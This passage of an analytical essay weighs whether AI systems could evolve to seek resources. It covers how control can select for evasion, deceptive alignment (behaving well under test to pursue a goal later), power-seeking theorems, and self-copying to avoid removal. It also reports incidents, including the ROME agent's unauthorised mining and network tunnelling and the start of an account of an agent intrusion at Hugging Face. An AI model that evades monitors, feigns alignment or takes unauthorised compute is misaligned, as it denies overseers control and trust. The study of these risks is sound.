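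In his answer, Boudry accepts that this kind of testing has risks but notes that breeders always worked this way. For thousands of years they selected dogs by appearance and behaviour while knowing nothing about genes. Darwin described the same limit in *On the Origin of Species*: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Breeding sometimes went wrong, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous. Farmers could recover from such a mistake because a potato grows only where someone plants it. A rare failure in a bred AI system would be much more serious if it let the system copy itself where nobody could remove it.

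### Antibiotics and evasion

The April paper's second argument about control is an analogy with antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. The paper argues that any attempt to control evolving AI will likewise select for the ability to get around the control, unless the control is completely effective.

Suppose 1,000 copies of a program are loose on the internet. In each generation, two new copies replace each old one, and people delete a fixed share of the new copies. One new copy in 10,000 is a variant that people delete only 30% of the time, so each variant leaves 1.4 surviving copies on average. The table compares a moderate check with a strict one.

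| | People delete 60% | People delete 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving copies per original program | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New copies made before the originals die out | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Expected number of evading variants | 1 | 0.25 |
| Evader's copies compared with an original's | 1.75 times as many | 7 times as many |

The strict check makes evasion far more valuable, as the April paper says. But it also leaves less time for an evader to appear, and one that does appear may die out by chance. Imperfect control can therefore succeed if it begins while there are few copies. If people started when there were a million copies, they could expect 1,000 evaders under the moderate check and 250 under the strict one, and both checks would almost certainly fail. Evaders would also appear more often if the program could redesign itself deliberately instead of depending on chance errors.

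Something similar can happen when people select AI systems the way breeders select animals. Boudry observes that AI companies retrain a model when they find deceptive behaviour, which lowers the fitness of deceptive systems. He regards this as domestication working as intended. But when retraining relies on a test, it can produce some systems that have stopped deceiving and others that deceive only outside the test. Whether the second kind becomes common depends on how easily training produces it compared with the first, and on whether people also monitor systems in use.

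If some AI systems did escape, Boudry expects an arms race without a permanent winner. Computer viruses have fought antivirus software for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He thinks well-behaved AI systems would help to hunt down the others. The history of computer viruses is reassuring about defenders' ability to respond, but less reassuring about evolution. Most viruses do not mutate, and people write the new strains, so Boudry and Friederich themselves consider viruses only marginally Darwinian. Boudry also admits that humans are an exception to his biological rule, because we wiped out several species of large animals, which he attributes to our unusual intelligence. He does not expect this exception to apply to escaped AI systems, because they would face domesticated ones. This assumes that the domesticated systems would be at least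 roughly as capable and would stay on our side.

### How near the ecosystem setting is

The April paper treats the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, because its agents rewrite themselves in an open-ended search. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests that largely decide which agents become parents, and that no agent reproduced in the wild. He is right about this system, because its agents could not change how it picked parents.

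Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder to classify. The April paper argues that no central breeder controls them. Even if the original developer selects for docility, later users may select for engagement, virality or the ability to get past filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced today's crops and breeds without a central plan, and their different preferences led to variety rather than one dominant type. If someone breeds an AI to be addictive, he argues, the harm comes from human greed, as it does with cigarettes.

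Boudry has the stronger argument about what to call this, but the label matters less for the premise about spread. If spammers keep the agents that are best at opening accounts and avoiding filters, agents that gather resources will multiply, whoever is to blame. Having many breeders also makes the behaviour harder to stop. In the earlier calculation, people could eliminate a variant with a small r by cutting h to zero. A company can do that by withdrawing its own product, but with an open-weight model, thousands of people would all have to stop using the variant, and some would be using it because it gathers resources.

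Müller and colleagues argue that the ecosystem setting is near, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but say that the ability makes a transition to that setting possible. The setting also requires that the copies vary in ways their own copies inherit, and that they keep finding machines to run on faster than people shut them down.

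*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. Software that copies itself onto machines that people build, power and repair does not meet this standard. It could still evolve, as parasites do in hosts they cannot build, but people would have ways to stop it that they do not have against bacteria.

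Boudry and Friederich argue that selection might never become blind, because a highly intelligent AI that controlled its own reproduction would plan its successors. But planning does not remove selection. In Harris's model, every program designs its successors, and lineages still compete. If several AI systems planned their successors differently, those whose plans produced more copies would become more common.

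The two sides disagree more about timing than about the long run. Boudry thinks it plausible that AI systems will eventually escape and reproduce, either by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had undergone selection in wild animals for a very long time, while AI systems have always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood their point, which was that people had known how such diseases could arise and could have done more to prevent them. The comparison therefore doesn't estimate how soon an AI ecosystem might appear.

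### Precaution and thresholds

Müller and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is a reason to act. They cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, so Müller and colleagues would base policy on the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

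Boudry thinks the precautionary principle counts the harm a technology might do and neglects the benefits of using it. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he is open to a narrower principle, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended, for risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible.

Precaution can justify acting before the evidence is complete, but it is not evidence that the ecosystem setting is likely or near. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents, the measure on which they agree, would sacrifice few benefits, so it does not need a precautionary argument. Precaution matters more for measures that would sacrifice more, such as complete central control over the reproduction of AI, which would probably rule out open-weight models altogether. To decide whether that is "cost-effective", a government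 would need some estimate of the danger.

Rana and Singh propose that regulators begin by assessing an AI system together with the software and services around it, looking for five properties that could form an evolutionary loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how such an assessment might go.

| Property to assess | In the Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| Creates copies or new instances by itself | Yes, within the experiment |
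| Passes on prompts, memories, tools or code | Yes, code |
| Can vary, for example by rewriting itself | Yes |
| Faces selection, for example by tests, sales or survival | Yes, by programming tests |
| Can reach browsers, cloud services, robots or institutions | Only to a limited extent |

The system is plainly a breeder setting, though it has most of the five properties. Those properties show whether something can evolve, but not who controls its evolution. Rana and Singh's proposed limits on release address control more directly. They would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers to be able to identify and revoke every variant. Rana and Singh also want isolated execution, independent logs of risky actions, and shutdown tests fixed in advance. Developers would keep lineage records showing which prompts, memories,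 tools and model changes each version inherited.

These are mostly rules that a system either meets or breaks, rather than measured quantities. A numerical threshold would need an estimate of r, the resources an agent can gain without people's support, compared with what its rivals receive, and nobody in the exchange offers that estimate. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) suggests some measurements that could help, including how risk changes from one update to the next, what successors inherit, and how unsafe behaviour spreads through a population. It also separates the rate of failures from their total number. If agents seized unauthorised resources ten times as often this year because people used them ten times as much, the rate per use would be the same and selection would not explain the increase.

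### Can usefulness reward gaining resources?

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, expects that systems slightly better at serving people will multiply and that those that fail to do what people want will die out. If he is right, AI might never acquire the drives that make animals compete.

Heylighen argues on biological grounds in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) that today's language models have no intrinsic motivation to preserve themselves, dominate others or compete for resources. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself and dies if its supply of food and energy stops. Natural selection has therefore given organisms internal preferences that anticipate danger, so that an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. A language model does not maintain itself. It produces text for others, and its goals come from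 the user's prompt.

This is a plausible account of why a model that nobody is using does not try to acquire electricity. But selection for usefulness may not keep resource-gathering rare, because gathering resources can be useful to the person who selects the system. Suppose a customer can buy either of two agents to attempt 100 jobs. The first completes 80 and uses $1 of computing per attempt. The second completes 90 and uses $3 per attempt. The second agent costs $200 more in total and completes ten more jobs, so the customer will prefer it if each completed job is worth more than $20.

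In ordinary commerce, the customer's bill limits how much computing an agent can profitably use. But suppose the agent that uses more computing gets $2 of it per job from somewhere else, perhaps by opening free trial accounts or using another department's machines. The customer now pays the same for either agent and gets more work from this one, so the customer will choose it however little each job is worth. Neither agent needs a drive to acquire anything, and the customer may not know where the extra computing came from.

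Selection for usefulness therefore favours agents that gather resources when they do more for their users and someone else pays. The owners of the accounts and machines can change this by detecting the use and charging the customer for it. If they recovered the full $2 per job, the resource-gathering agent's extra results would again have to be worth the cost. If they caught only half of the use and charged no penalty, that agent would still have an advantage whenever a completed job was worth more than $10.

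## From selected behaviour to planning, and whether planners seek resources

Customers may keep an agent because it runs cheaply on other people's accounts, without knowing why it opens those accounts. It may have inherited a routine for opening accounts from ancestors that scored well by using it, or it may be a planner that opens accounts because it predicts that the extra computing will help it finish the job. Both kinds of agent would behave alike in the setting where customers selected them, but perhaps very differently elsewhere. The carry-over premise therefore depends largely on whether selection produces planners and on what those planners pursue.

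### A selected habit and a plan

Suppose two route-finding programs run on a shared computer where a command called ADD gives a program four more processors. One issues ADD at the start of every run out of habit, inherited from ancestors that did the same and found better routes. The other is a planner, which issues ADD because it predicts that more processors will let it examine more routes and find a shorter one. If they earn the same score on this computer, selection there cannot favour either. The table shows how they might differ in new settings.

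| New setting | Program with the habit | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| The command has a different name | Issues the old command, which fails | Looks for the new command |
| Each extra processor lowers the score | Takes the processors anyway | Takes them only if the gain exceeds the penalty |
| There is no such command, but the program controls some money | Does nothing | Could rent processors elsewhere |
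| The program already has the shortest route | Takes the processors anyway | Has no reason to take them |

So a planner can gather resources in settings its ancestors never met and in ways they never used. It can also stop when resources no longer help, which the program with the habit can't do.

Some selected behaviours carry over well to new settings, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's working methods did. Thompson's circuits also adapted to a new part of their chip, but only through further trials and selection there. A planner with an accurate model of the world can succeed on its first attempt, without earlier failures that people could notice and respond to.

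The difference between selected behaviour and planning is one of degree, because planners vary in how much of the world they represent. A program that can predict the effect of more processors, but represents nothing about money or people, will not open a bank account. Researchers can test how far a program's planning extends by changing what a resource does and seeing whether the program's behaviour changes too, because watching it in its usual setting won't show this.

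### How selection could produce a planner with a different goal

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the standard account of this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They distinguish the outer process, which searches for a program that scores well, from a mesa-optimiser, a program that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. That objective may differ from the score used to select the program.

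Selection might favour planners because they are compact. If a task has 10 features that can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 possible situations, and a program made only of separate habits might need a response for each. With 20 features, there are over a million. A planner can cover every situation with a model of how the task works, a goal and a method of search. On a single narrow task, a habit is usually more efficient because planning takes time.

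Selection acts on what a planner does, so any goal that leads to high-scoring behaviour in the settings used for selection will survive. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned both to pursue keys and to open chests, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to cut down trees as fast as possible in places with many trees, and then deforested new places. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from specification gaming because the agent can learn a different goal even when the score rewards exactly what the designers want.

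The keys were a resource useful only for opening chests, but the agent came to collect them even when it left the chests alone. If selection turned a means into an end for a planner in the same way, the planner would gather resources even where they did not help with anything else. The experiment does not show that this agent planned, since a simple habit of moving towards keys would produce much the same behaviour.

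Thorstad doubts that such errors would grow into catastrophic ones. He argues that broader training makes them rarer, and that language models understand instructions too well to pursue a badly worded goal at any cost. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because how a model describes its choices in a conversation may differ from what it does over a long task when a forbidden step would help. Thorstad's stronger point is that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes near the scale that the argument for catastrophe requires, and that many involve very simple systems.

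### The analogy with human evolution

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an example of a selection process that produced planners with goals of their own. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but the people it produced pursue food, affection, status and comfort. For most of human history, pursuing these goals tended to produce descendants. Contraception, which many people use to have sex without having children, weakened that connection much faster than selection could change human desires.

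Critics of the analogy point out that natural selection acts on genes, which build a brain that then learns much of what it values during its lifetime. Reinforcement learning adjusts the connections that produce the behaviour, so it may control a system's goals more precisely than natural selection does. This objection is reasonable for trained neural networks but weaker for evolutionary algorithms, which keep or discard a program as a unit.

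Developers also have foresight. They can test a system in unfamiliar settings and retrain it if its goal turns out to be wrong, whereas evolution could not prepare for contraception. This helps with any divergence that somebody thinks to test for.

Another objection is that humans are only one case, and not an especially clear failure. There are more than eight billion of us, so our other goals have not stopped our genes from spreading. Fierce competition over many generations also didn't make most people want unlimited wealth. Some accumulate far more than they could use, but many turn down better-paid work for the sake of their families or free time. Humans show that selection can produce planners whose goals differ from what it selects for, but they are poor evidence about how often this would happen in AI or whether those planners would be greedy.

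### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

Designers might be able to predict some of a planner's behaviour even if they do not know its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such a drive need not involve any feeling or urge. His argument about resources is as follows.

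1. An advanced AI system has goals and chooses the actions that it predicts will best achieve them.
2. For almost any goal, a system can achieve more if it has more resources.
3. So, unless something counteracts the tendency, the system will try to acquire resources.

Omohundro bases the premise about choice on self-improvement. He expects goal-seeking systems to study and improve themselves, which leads them to express their goals as utility functions that give each outcome a number for how strongly the system prefers it. He also expects almost all such systems to protect their utility functions from change, prevent damage to themselves and use their resources efficiently.

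A system can protect itself by making copies. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains that a system has reason to spread its copies over different places, so that losing one matters less. Each copy would usually still try to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. A planner could therefore become a replicator even if nobody had selected its ancestors for copying themselves.

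The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known version of the idea in 2012. His argument also uses the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

1. Intelligence alone does not determine what an agent ultimately wants.
2. For a wide range of final goals and situations, having resources would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal.
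3. So a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue resources, even if their final goals are very different.

Bostrom makes the same claim about survival, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent and developing technology. In his example, an agent whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers. If people were using those computers or might switch the agent off, it would have a reason to remove those people.

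### Useful, sought and sought without limit

Bostrom's conclusion does not follow from his premises alone, since something can be useful without being worth the effort of getting it. Suppose a planner is searching for a short route before a deadline. It can double its speed by renting a second processor, but arranging this takes 20 minutes, during which it cannot search. If 60 minutes remain, it should rent, because 40 minutes at double speed is equivalent to 80 at its current speed. If only 30 remain, it should keep searching with one processor, because renting would leave 10 minutes at double speed, equivalent to 20. In both cases, a second processor would be useful if it were free and available immediately. Once the planner can prove that it has found the shortest route, another processor is no longer useful.

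Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things, such as resources, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Evidence that resources are useful supports only Goal Realization.

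The other claims are harder to establish, partly because agents have several goals. Thorstad says money would help with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The carry-over premise needs only a modest form of goal pursuit, but the power premise is much closer to Thorstad's catastrophic claim.

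### Counting the goals that favour more options

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to replace the intuition behind the thesis with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a small version of their problem, an agent begins at a junction between two rooms. The left room has one exit, to end state A, and the right room has three, to B, C and D. Only the end states give any reward, and the agent stays forever in the one it reaches.

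We know nothing about its goal, so we give the four end states the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in each of the 24 possible orders. The highest reward is at A in 6 of them and at B, C or D in the other 18, so 75% of the assignments favour going right. If the right-hand room had nine exits, the figure would be 90%.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment makes A better than B, C and D, swapping the rewards of A and B means the agent should go right instead. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if it passes this kind of comparison whatever the starting rewards.

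Their general setting has a finite set of states, a reward for each state and a discount rate γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its full value. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. They define the power of a state s, as Thorstad restates it, by:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the total discounted reward from following the best policy from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. If each end state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, the room with one exit has a power of 1/2. The room with three exits has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three such rewards.

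The theorem applies when the possible futures after one action include a relabelled copy of those after another, and no other action leads to either set of futures. For "most" reward functions, the agent then does at least as well by keeping more options open. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents that care almost as much about the future as the present would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

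Whether most rewards favour going right can depend on the agent's patience, γ. In a modified version of the small example, going left leads straight to A, while going right takes one extra step through an empty room. With the same random rewards, the share favouring right is 0.75γ, which is 71% if γ is 0.95 but only 45% if γ is 0.6. The theorem does not cover this case, because the futures on the right no longer include a copy of the one on the left.

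The result also assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy for its rewards, whereas a selected program only has to do better than its competitors. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) extended the approach to some non-optimal decision-makers, and Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) applied it to trained agents. Turner has since cautioned against treating the original theorem as a prediction about trained systems.

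### What a count of goals can predict

The most important assumption is about how goals are distributed. If training makes A the best outcome for 90% of the agents it produces, 90% will go left, even though 75% of the possible reward assignments favour going right.

Thorstad illustrates this objection with his own preference for helping an old woman across the street over robbing her. If one listed many other ways he might harm her, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but that would not make it any more likely that he could have turned out to be a criminal. Similarly, an agent acts on the goal it has, and rearrangements of that goal matter only if training could easily have produced them.

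He also shows that the count depends on how we describe the options. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move among but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the junction example, replacing A with nine such states would make 75% of the reward assignments favour going left. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland, which would make unwanted power-seeking easy to prevent. If we reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as nearly the same, we have assumed something about its goals and can no longer rely on counting.

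A defender of the theorem could accept both objections and still find it useful. It shows that an agent can have a reason to keep its options open even if it has no special liking for power, so designers should not assume that a harmless goal will lead to harmless behaviour. But estimating how many real systems would behave this way requires knowing which goals their training or selection tends to produce.

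### Gallow on random desires

Other philosophers have asked whether the thesis holds even if a planner's goals are random. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He assumes that the amount we expect her to like a world is the same for every possible world, that she is as likely to like a world more than expected as to like it less by the same amount, and that knowing her attitude to one world doesn't help us predict her attitude to another.

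For a single decision between two acts, he proves that Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them is to take resources. She might care about what the resources would bring, but she might equally care about what she would have to do to get them. If her only desire is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would just delay the milk. With three acts, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one, and with four, at least 12.5%.

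Gallow does find some biases, including that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over several possible worlds, so it tends to be middling. An act with a certain outcome is more likely to be extremely good or extremely bad, and Sia chooses the extremely good ones. This bias has no obvious connection with resources, and becoming more intelligent or inventing new technology might well leave more to chance.

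She also has a bias towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose a or b, or change them in a way that will certainly make her choose a. Two of the three possible results involve keeping her desires, so if each result is equally likely to be the one she likes best, she will keep them two times in three. Gallow regards this as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

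Finally, Sia tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later. If she can take one prize now and end the game, or wait and choose one of three later prizes, she will wait three times in four. This matches the junction example, but Gallow argues that it is not a bias towards survival. In one of his games, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play, because more of her possible plans begin with playing.

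Resources often allow more choices later, so Gallow's results are compatible with some resource-gathering. But they do not support the claim that agents with random desires gather resources by default, and he notes that an agent can be more likely to do something without being likely to do it. Eliminating people might even leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents create many of the decisions she would face.

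### Sharadin on what resources are compared with

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that if promoting a goal means making it more likely, then whether acquiring resources promotes a goal depends on the alternative. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal compared with having none. But this gives an agent a dangerous reason to acquire them only if it has to choose between everything and nothing, and people could prevent that choice by guaranteeing every agent a moderate amount.

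The claim would be more worrying if extreme amounts of resources promoted almost any goal better than moderate amounts, but Sharadin thinks they don't. If his goal is to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop, he is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

One could reply that almost nothing is certain, so even a very rich customer could buy a second shop in case the first one closed. Suppose success is worth 100 units to an agent, and moving from moderate to extreme resources raises its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%. The extra resources are worth 0.9 units. The agent has a reason to pursue them, but will do so only if the expected downsides, including the risk of failure and any harm it cares about, total less than 0.9 units. Sharadin agrees that such reasons could exist and be very weak.

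Some people expect a superintelligent agent to face so few drawbacks in acquiring resources that even a weak reason to do so would be enough. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes that the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. That is right about moral drawbacks and about time that the agent would rather spend on something else. But greater ability can reduce some drawbacks for many different goals, by making attempts faster or less likely to fail. The argument that the drawbacks would be small therefore has some force, especially for an agent with no aversion to harming people.

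Sharadin's example also doesn't cover open-ended goals. An agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible can always use another computer. Neither Bostrom nor Sharadin can determine from the meaning of "promote" whether selection tends to produce goals like buying gum or goals like calculating pi.

### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to the sceptics with a more general model than Turner's. His agents maximise expected utility, meaning they choose the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Each option offers a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes, and an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider set.

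An agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones, because the wider set cannot be worse and might be better. If the position expands the set in every direction, an agent that cares at all about which outcome occurs is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to expanding the set in this way, though he acknowledges that treating them as useful for every possible end is an idealisation.

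Gallow objected that if power requires no sacrifice, it is useful in the same trivial way as birthday candles that require none. Tarsney replies that his result also shows that agents will make sacrifices for power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 with its present resources and 0.9 with more. Trying to gain more carries a probability p of the worst outcome, which has a utility of 0. The attempt is worthwhile if 0.9 × (1 − p) is greater than 0.6, so the agent should accept any risk below one-third.

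Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that we cannot always rank the options by how much power they give an agent. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. Which position is better depends on the agent's utility function.

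| Agent | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome (0) and likes the other three (1 each) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one outcome (1) and dislikes the other three (0 each) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Instrumental convergence therefore gives no prediction here without further information about the agent's goals. It is most informative about agents that already have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Nearly every agent in Tarsney's model would find this attractive unless its present prospects were already very good or the attempt required giving up a great deal. In a world with many powerful agents, where none could hope to control everything and trying carries great risks, the thesis may be of little use for predicting what an AI system would do.

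Tarsney also distinguishes gaining power from taking it away from others. If friends ordering pizza would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, each would have complete power over the order. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

### Whether selection filters the goals

Gallow and Tarsney both ask what follows if we know almost nothing about a planner's goals. Thorstad builds on Gallow and concludes that the argument needs more specific assumptions about how systems learn and what goals they have. Selection could provide such an assumption, because evolved planners would have whichever goals led their ancestors to leave the most copies.

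Suppose that only one in ten of the planners produced by random variation gathers extra resources, and that these planners leave 10% more copies per generation than the others. They would make up half the population after about 23 generations and 93% after 50. Most surviving planners could therefore gather resources even if critics are right that most possible goals do not lead to it. This would support Hendrycks's argument from competition, but only where gathering resources leads to more copies. A planner that collected computers to calculate pi would spread only if it also used some of them to run copies of itself, or if people copied it for its results.

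In a breeder setting, which goals survive selection depends on the test. If every planner receives a fixed amount of computing and cannot gain more, a planner with a modest goal and one with an unlimited goal may score the same. Selection will then neither favour nor remove the unlimited goal, and people may discover it only after release, when the planner first has a chance to gain resources.

A planner could also recognise the test and hold back on purpose. In what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a planner with the wrong goal behaves well while people can still modify or discard it, so that it can pursue its goal later. To have a reason to pretend, it needs only a goal that extends beyond the test and enough understanding to predict that failing would prevent it from achieving that goal. It does not already have to be selfish, contrary to Boudry and Friederich's objection.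 The bias towards keeping desires that Gallow describes gives this possibility some support. But selection would still have to produce such a goal before removing the planners that have it, and a planner that cares only about the task in front of it has no reason to pretend.

Some researchers argue that strong selection would also produce agents that maximise expected utility, because other agents can fall into patterns of choice that guarantee a loss. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument, although his own results assume agents that do maximise expected utility. Selection works only against losses that a population encounters, and the effort of avoiding every possible loss may outweigh the benefit. Evolved planners might therefore pursue resources in some situations and ignore equally good opportunities in others.

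Selection also does not necessarily favour taking resources without limit. Suppose the first extra processor lets a program leave 10% more copies, the second adds 5%, the third 3% and the fourth 1%, while holding each one reduces the number of copies by 2%. Selection will favour programs that take three. A planner that always sought more would leave fewer copies than rivals that stopped there.

But a limit on what each program takes does not limit what its descendants take together. Suppose 1,000 programs each need one machine and have no use for a second, and each leaves an average of 1.1 copies per generation that find machines of their own. After 50 generations, their descendants would occupy about 117,000 machines, though none had sought more than one. Thorstad's objections concern how much an individual agent would want, so they do not rule out this kind of growth. It would depend on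 how many machines the programs could reach and how quickly people could take them back.

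## What AI systems trained on scores have done to gain resources and access

AI agents have already gained access to machines that nobody meant them to use, which gives some evidence on the carry-over premise. Developers trained nearly all of these agents by reinforcement learning and similar methods, not by evolutionary search, so these cases show what optimising for a score can produce, but not how selection would spread that behaviour through a population.

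An agent's taking resources without permission has three likely explanations. The agent may have a general tendency to gather resources. It may be pursuing a high score on one test and taking whatever seems to help. Or the test may be faulty, for example because nobody could pass it honestly. Two experiments would help distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | If the agent already has full marks | If people repair the test |
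|---|---|---|
| Tendency to gather resources | Keeps gathering | Keeps gathering where it can |
| Pursuit of the test score | Stops | Looks for another shortcut if that is easier than the task |
| Faulty test | Stops | Mostly does the task as intended |

Investigators can rarely run these experiments after an incident, and a faulty test can bring out a tendency that training had already produced. In most cases, investigators can therefore only judge which explanation accounts for most of the behaviour.

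### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example from OpenAI. The researchers trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated game, in a play area with walls, boxes and two ramps. After a preparation phase, hiders earned 1 point at each step if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 otherwise. Seekers earned the opposite. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Agents earned no points for grabbing or locking objects.

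| Games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Early on | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb onto boxes and ride them to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

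By the end, the hiders were trying to control every movable object, including boxes they had no use for, because the seekers could have used them. Pursuit of the score fully explains this, since competition had made it worthwhile to keep objects from the other side. The agents learned to do so without any reward for owning things. Box-riding also depended on a quirk of the simulation that let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground.

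Baker and colleagues checked whether the trained agents' skills carried over to new tests of abilities such as navigation and construction. On several tests, these agents learned faster or did better than agents trained from scratch, but the differences were modest.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

The reported case that looks most like resource-gathering for its own sake involves ROME, a programming agent that an Alibaba team built on one of the company's language models. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes what happened in a section on training data. The episode became widely known in March 2026, through headlines such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

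Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the servers on which the team was training ROME. They included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large amounts of calculation. The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, but the violations recurred across several runs, at times when the training logs showed the agent using tools and running code. In one episode, the agent had opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone control the machine remotely. The team also found that processors meant for training had been used for mining.

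The team says that none of this was requested in a prompt or required by the tasks. They call the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. Press reports went further. ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) says the team claimed that ROME acquired resources in pursuit of its training objective, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) links the case to instrumental convergence.

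ROME's mining was an instrumental goal only if ROME predicted that the money or the outside connection would help it achieve something. The team's account of the episodes quotes no such reasoning, and it omits the number of episodes, the amount of computing used, who would have received the money, and whether episodes with mining earned more reward. If they did not, training would not have systematically favoured mining, though mining might still have become more common by chance if it happened to occur in episodes that succeeded for other reasons.

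ROME might also have run someone else's mining software. Chang (2026), in *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*, reports a warning from China's cybersecurity agency that malicious add-ons for AI agents can trick users into running such software. ROME's training tasks drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories, so a task could in principle have contained something similar. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the team reports only that the agent started the steps that led to the traffic, which would be true whether it set out to mine or ran a program that contained mining software.

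Pursuit of a higher score is a poor explanation for the mining, which took processors away from training and was not needed for the tasks. A faulty set-up explains how the traffic got out but not why the agent produced it. The agent may have had a tendency to seek resources, but the published evidence does not distinguish this from an accident of exploration or malicious code. In response, the team built examples in which an agent completes a task safely despite a tempting but forbidden shortcut, and added them to ROME's later training.

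### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is much better documented. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym test to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and return a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

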